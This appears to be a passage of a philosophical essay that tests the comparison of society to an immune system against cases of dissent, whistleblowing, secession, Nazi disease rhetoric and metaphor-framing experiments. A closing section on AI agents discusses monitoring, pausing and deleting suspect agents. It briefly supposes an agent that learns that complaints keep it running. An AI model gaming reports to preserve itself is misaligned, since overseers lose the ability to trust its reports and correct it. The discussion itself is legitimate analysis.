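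Other philosophers replied that weighing one person's loss against another's gain does not require treating them as parts of one being. R. M. Hare argued that equal concern for people simply means giving equal weight to everyone's interests (quoted in *sacrifice and separate persons*, 2005). In *Libertarianism Without Foundations* (1981), Nagel pointed out that most of us think it is worse for ten people to be harmed than for one, and that we can think so without any "silly idea of a social entity."

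Nagel's reply is convincing, so the separateness of persons does not by itself rule out all weighing of one person's loss against other people's gains. But it does mean that comparing society to a body isn't enough to justify such weighing. A patient can recover when a tumour is removed, but an executed rebel has no share in his society's recovery. Anyone who defends the execution has to explain why other people's gain justifies the rebel's loss, and the example of surgery doesn't explain that.

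### Rights, proof, proportion and appeal

Every society restrains some people for the benefit of others. Courts imprison violent offenders, and health officers quarantine people who have done nothing wrong. Even Nozick, who wanted a very small state, thought it should punish theft and assault. A defender of premise 4 can therefore say that we already accept its main idea.

We also expect the restraint placed on a person to be no greater than the danger justifies. Mary Mallon was a cook in New York who carried typhoid without feeling ill. Health officials isolated her in 1907 and released her in 1910 after she promised to stop cooking. In 1915 they found her cooking at a hospital where about 25 people had caught the disease, and they isolated her again until she died in 1938. Yet the city knew of many other healthy carriers and left most of them free, as the historian Judith Walzer Leavitt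 describes in *Typhoid Mary* (1996). The danger to the public justified keeping Mallon out of kitchens, but it is much harder to see how it justified 23 more years of isolation.

Rights limit what officials may do to a person, even when doing more would be useful. Nozick held that these rights exist before any social contract and bind governments as well as individuals (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*). A milder view is that rights are very strong but may give way to prevent a catastrophe. Nozick left open whether they may.

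Proving guilt requires showing that a particular person did something already defined as an offense, and giving her a chance to dispute the evidence, which a killer T cell's target doesn't have. Belonging to a suspicious group is never enough, because most of the people flagged in a search for rare offenders are harmless.

Proportion requires the penalty to fit the offence. The immune system kills a slightly abnormal cell in the same way as a very dangerous one. A state could probably stop train fare dodging by imprisoning offenders for life, but the penalty would be far worse than the offence.

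A cell that has dismantled itself cannot be restored, but an independent court can correct a mistake on appeal if the punishment can still be stopped or reversed. The Death Penalty Information Center counts at least 200 people whom American courts have sentenced to death since 1973 and who were later exonerated.

If these four conditions are met, a society may restrain some of its members for the common good. But the conditions come from law and morality, and they provide most of the justification for the restraint. Someone who accepts them could defend a prison sentence without comparing society to a body.

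### Why dissent differs from cheating

A cheater usually wants other people to keep following the rule he breaks. A tax evader, for instance, does best when everyone else pays. A dissident thinks the rule is wrong and wants it changed for everyone. In 1846 Henry David Thoreau spent a night in jail for refusing to pay a tax, in protest against slavery and the American war with Mexico. Unlike an evader, he refused openly and wanted his neighbours to refuse as well.

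Rawls made this openness part of his definition of civil disobedience, a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of law, usually meant to change the law or a policy. Openness helps distinguish dissidents from cheats, but imperfectly, because a dissident under a dictatorship may have to hide and a cheat can claim to be acting on principle.

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) gives three reasons for a society to hear its dissidents. The opinion it suppresses may be true, and those who suppress it are assuming that they can't be mistaken. It may also be partly true and supply something the accepted view lacks. Even a completely false opinion is useful, because people forget the reasons for their own view if they never have to defend it. Cells can't learn anything comparable from a neighboring cell's mutated protein.

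Mill called the idea that truth always triumphs over persecution a pleasant falsehood, and listed religious movements that persecutors had crushed. If he is right, the fact that a group was crushed is no evidence that it was dangerous.

Mill also accepted that speech can cause harm that justifies punishment. A newspaper may print that corn dealers starve the poor, but a speaker may deserve punishment for saying so to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. The opinion is the same in both cases, but Mill considers what expressing it is likely to make people do there and then, which a search for deviant ideas would miss.

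The economist Albert Hirschman reached a related conclusion from studying organisations. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), he writes that when an organisation gets worse, people can leave, which he calls exit, or complain and try to change it, which he calls voice. Managers learn that something is wrong when people leave, and can learn what it is from complaints. Hirschman noticed that rail service in Nigeria stayed poor despite competition from lorries. The customers most likely to complain had switched to road transport, and the government covered the railways' losses, so managers had little reason to improve the service.

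A government that jails its critics and closes its borders loses both kinds of information. Expelling critics isn't much better. Hirschman argued in 1993 that discontented East Germans had for decades weakened opposition at home by leaving for the West, which made the regime look more stable than it was. In 1989 a new wave of departures encouraged protests by those who stayed, and the regime collapsed within months.

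### A tax evader, a whistleblower and a secessionist

Suppose that 1,000 residents each owe £1,000 in tax, and that the money pays for services worth £1,500 to each of them. A resident who evades the tax keeps £1,000 and loses only £1.50 in services, because the other £1,498.50 of the loss falls on everyone else. If all evade, each ends up £500 worse off than if all had paid. The evader therefore fits the definition of a cheater very well, and someone who thinks of society as a body will correctly identify him as one.

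The comparison is a poor guide to how to treat a tax evader, though. An evader can pay what he owes and go back to work, much as a honeybee worker does after other workers eat her egg. If inspectors catch one evader in ten, the fine for evading £1,000 has to exceed £9,000, on top of the unpaid tax, to make evasion unprofitable on average. If they catch one in three, it only has to exceed £2,000. Better detection thus allows milder punishment. Prevention may reduce evasion more than either. The American tax authority estimates that people misreport about 1% of wages, which employers report and withhold tax from, but 55% of income with little or no third-party reporting.

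Nozick would object that taxing earnings is on a par with forced labour, at least when the money pays for more than protecting people's rights. Most of us disagree with him, but his objection shows that even calling a tax evader a cheat depends on judging the tax to be fair.

A whistleblower is harder to classify. On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned former classmates in a private chat about patients who seemed to have SARS. Police reprimanded him and made him sign a statement that his comments were false. He caught the disease, now known as Covid-19, and died in February 2020. The following month, after an official inquiry, the police withdrew the reprimand and apologised to his family. Li was wrong about which virus it was, though it was a close relative of the one that causes SARS. His warning was an example of Mill's partly true opinion, and people urgently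 needed to hear the true part.

Li was more like a cell that presents an abnormal fragment to T cells than like a deviant cell, but anyone who judged him by whether he departed from expected behaviour would have classed him as deviant. This mistake is possible because "the whole" can mean more than one thing. A hospital employee also belongs to the public that the hospital serves, and a disclosure may hurt the hospital while protecting the public. Some leaks do endanger people for no good purpose. To identify them, we need to know whether the claim was true, whether the leaker could have raised it safely inside the organisation, and whether she revealed more than necessary.

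Comparing a state to a body can make secession look like the loss of a limb or a tumour that harms the rest of the body, but it can also make it look like a strawberry runner that takes root as a new plant. Norwegians voted by 368,208 to 184 in 1905 to end their union with Sweden, and both countries prospered afterwards. A writer who liked that result could choose the strawberry runner. The biology doesn't favour any of these images, because whether the two countries could live separately depended on facts about Norway and Sweden.

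Secession can also do harm. The American states that seceded in 1860 and 1861 did so mainly to protect slavery, and nearly four million enslaved people had no say in the decision. In 1998, Canada's Supreme Court considered a peaceful dispute over whether Quebec could leave. It held that Quebec had no right to secede unilaterally, but that a clear vote to leave on a clear question would oblige the rest of Canada to negotiate. The court treated secession as a claim to examine, and considered minorities and the terms of departure.

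The body model correctly identifies the tax evader but suggests the wrong treatment, and it misclassifies both the whistleblower and many secessionists. It treats existing rules and borders as necessary for a society's survival, but the whistleblower and the secessionist dispute those very rules and borders.

### Cancer and parasites as political language

Susan Sontag wrote *Illness as Metaphor* (1978) after treatment for breast cancer. She objected that using disease as a metaphor shames the sick and does harm in politics. "To describe a phenomenon as a cancer is an incitement to violence," she wrote, because it makes people fatalistic and seems to justify severe measures. She admitted that she had once used the metaphor herself, when she called the white race the cancer of human history.

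Sontag thought that writers from Plato to Hobbes had used illness more hopefully, to urge rulers to restore a lost balance. This is broadly true of Hobbes, though John of Salisbury had already recommended amputation. A comparison with cancer also doesn't always encourage violence. In 1973 John Dean, a White House lawyer, warned President Nixon of a cancer close to the presidency. He meant the cover-up of the Watergate burglary, a danger created by the people in charge.

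The Nazis' use of such language supports Sontag's fear more than any other example. The linguist Andreas Musolff traces it in *Metaphor, Nation and the Holocaust* (2010). In *Mein Kampf*, Hitler described Jews as parasites in the body of other peoples and carriers of infection, and presented their removal as a cure. In *The Nazi Doctors* (1986), the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton recounts that a prisoner asked Fritz Klein, an SS doctor, how he reconciled the killing with his medical oath. Klein answered that he would remove a gangrenous appendix from a diseased body, and that the Jews were the appendix in the body of mankind.

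Officials also acted on the comparison as if it were literally true. The historian Christopher Browning has shown that German public health officials in occupied Poland called Jews natural carriers of typhus and used this claim to argue for sealing them into ghettos. In Warsaw the occupiers crowded more than 400,000 people together with little food or soap, and these conditions spread the disease that officials had used to justify the ghetto.

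Historians disagree about how much this language contributed to the killing. Jeffrey Herf argues in *The Jewish Enemy* (2006) that wartime propaganda relied above all on a political accusation, that an international Jewish conspiracy had started the war and meant to exterminate the Germans. This accusation treated Jews as able to plan, which germs are not. Alexander Landry and colleagues analysed Nazi propaganda in 2022 and found that it increasingly denied Jews ordinary human mental experience before the mass killing began, and attributed more planning and intention to them afterwards. Disease language may have weakened people's sympathy while stories of a plot gave them a motive, but an analysis of texts can't show how readers responded.

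### Crime as a beast or a virus

In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) tested readers' responses with a much milder subject, rising crime in a fictional city called Addison. They gave 485 students a short report with identical statistics, but half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and half that it was a virus infecting it. When asked what Addison should do, 74% of the beast group mainly proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56% of the virus group. The rest mainly proposed social reform. Only 3% named the metaphor as an influence on their answer.

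In a second experiment the reports differed by a single word, and the gap was almost as large. The gap disappeared when readers supplied a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report without the metaphor. When readers chose what to investigate further, 40% of the beast group and 22% of the virus group picked police or prisons. But the metaphor made no difference to this choice when it came in the report's last sentence. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that an early metaphor influences how people interpret what they read next.

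Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, could not reproduce the effect in any of four experiments, the largest with 1,026 people. They added a version that simply called crime a problem, and removed other phrases that might support a metaphor, such as the city's weakened "defense systems". In the two experiments that measured opinion before and after reading, support for enforcement rose whichever version people read.

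Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, blamed neighbourhood watch programmes, one of the five policies that readers could choose. Earlier raters had considered these programmes closer to enforcement, but new raters considered them closer to reform. In data pooled from one of Steen's experiments and a new one, 54% of beast readers and 61% of virus readers chose enforcement if neighbourhood watch is counted as enforcement, the reverse of the original result. If it is counted as reform, the figures are 34% and 30%.

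Changing the classification after seeing a failed replication invites suspicion, even when new ratings support the change. Thibodeau and Boroditsky therefore ran another experiment that left out the disputed policy and offered only a choice between street patrols and better education.

| Experiment | Answers analysed | Enforcement after "beast" | Enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky 2011, vivid metaphors | 455 | 74% | 56% |
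| Thibodeau and Boroditsky 2011, one word changed | 246 | 71% | 54% |
| Steen and colleagues 2014, largest experiment | 697 | 53% | 55% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky 2015, two policies | 521 | 61% | 53% |

The row for Steen and colleagues gives people's first choices, with neighbourhood watch counted as enforcement. The difference in the last row is less than half as large as in the first, and only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.039).

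Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, reported a successful replication with 115 participants. Their result (*p* = 0.034) came from a one-sided test that excluded the quarter of answers that mixed reform and enforcement equally. With those answers included, the difference was no longer significant. FORRT's *Metaphors We Think With*, an entry in a database of replications, lists this study as successful and as the only replication on record, and omits Steen's results.

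The experiments suggest that a single metaphor has at most a small effect on what people think about crime. They also omit the comparison most relevant here, between two metaphors that Thibodeau and Boroditsky distinguish but did not test separately: crime as a disease inside one social organism, such as a cancer, and crime as an infection that passes between individuals. In their results, the disease metaphor made people less punitive than the beast metaphor did. A cancer metaphor might have the opposite effect, since people associate cancer with cutting out and killing.

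Reading one report about Addison is also very different from living through years of propaganda backed by a police state. A review of 109 studies, *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), found that the metaphors researchers analyse in real political discourse are typically more negative and extreme than those they test on readers. Small effects in the laboratory therefore don't mean that the Nazis' language was harmless, though we can't isolate from the historical record how much harm it did.

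### Esposito and Derrida on self-destructive protection

The philosopher Roberto Esposito uses the idea of immunity to criticize governments that claim to protect their people. His book *Immunitas* (2002) begins with the Latin word *munus*, a duty or gift that a person owes to others. Members of a community share such duties, while someone with immunity is exempt from them. Esposito argues that modern states protect people mainly by shielding them from one another, and that past a certain point this shielding destroys the common life it was meant to preserve.

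In *Bíos* (2004), Esposito treats Nazism as the extreme case. The regime claimed to protect the life of the German people by killing those it considered diseased, and in March 1945 Hitler ordered the destruction of the infrastructure that Germans needed to survive. Esposito keeps the idea of immunity but takes pregnancy as a better model, because the mother's body protects a foetus that is partly foreign to it.

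Jacques Derrida preferred the word "autoimmunity". His main political example, in *Rogues* (2003), is Algeria. An Islamist party won the first round of parliamentary elections there in December 1991 and seemed likely to win the second. In January the army cancelled the vote, supposedly to save democracy from a party that might abolish it. The civil war that followed killed tens of thousands of people, by some estimates as many as 200,000. Derrida thought every democracy faces this risk, because it has to let its opponents run in elections to be a democracy at all.

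Derrida's account doesn't describe autoimmune disease accurately. He writes of a living thing that destroys its own protection, which is closer to what happens in AIDS, when the body loses the immune cells that defend it. In an autoimmune disease such as type 1 diabetes, the defences work vigorously but attack the wrong cells. The Algerian army did something like both when it suspended elections, which protect citizens against their rulers, and attacked part of the population it claimed to defend.

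Esposito's argument is more than a metaphor because it partly returns the word "immunity" to law, where, as Cohen's history shows, it was used long before it entered medicine. But a shared word doesn't show that law and the body work alike. Removing regulatory T cells predicts autoimmune disease in mice, but neither philosopher offers a mechanism that would predict when protection becomes destructive in a society. To judge the Algerian case, we would need to know whether the Islamists would have ended elections and what else the army could have done. The idea of autoimmunity gives us a reason to ask these questions, but we need political evidence to answer them.

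Protection does not always end in disaster, either. West Germany's constitution let its Federal Constitutional Court ban parties that sought to abolish democracy, and the court banned two in the 1950s. In 2017 it refused to ban the far-right NPD, finding that the party had such aims but was too weak to have a real prospect of achieving them. Such a ban still restricts dissent, but the government must convince judges it does not control, and it must prove more than a party's dislike of democracy.

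### AI agents without interests

If an AI agent has no interests, meaning that nothing can go well or badly from its own point of view, then deleting it does not wrong it, and the separateness of persons gives no reason to spare it. We would not owe it a hearing or a proportionate penalty for its own sake. Shulman's question of whether a copied mind would consent to deletion would also not arise.

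Nobody can yet be sure which AI agents, if any, have interests. An operator could pause a suspect agent and keep a saved copy so that a mistake could be reversed, somewhat like a court decision on appeal. But someone might steal or restart the copy of a dangerous agent.

Errors matter even if the agent can't suffer from them. If a monitoring system wrongly shuts down an agent that schedules surgery at a hospital, the patients bear the harm. They still have reason to want good evidence, a measured response and someone who can reverse the decision.

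Mill's argument also partly holds, because a warning can be useful whoever or whatever produces it. For instance, an agent might refuse to alter a factory's safety records and report the request to an inspector. The definition of a misaligned agent mentions both its designers and the people it serves, who may want different things. A dishonest manager would consider this agent misaligned, while the factory's workers would think it was doing its job. If the manager alone decides what counts as deviance, he can delete every agent that refuses.

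The danger is greater with AI agents than with human staff. A manager who wants employees to falsify records has to find people willing to do it and trust them to keep quiet, but he could copy one compliant agent a thousand times. The risk is smaller if the people who define deviance don't benefit from the agents' work, and if outsiders can inspect the record of deletions. It also helps to give agents a way to report objections to someone outside the manager's control. Someone would have to check each report, since an agent may be mistaken or may have learned that complaints keep it running.
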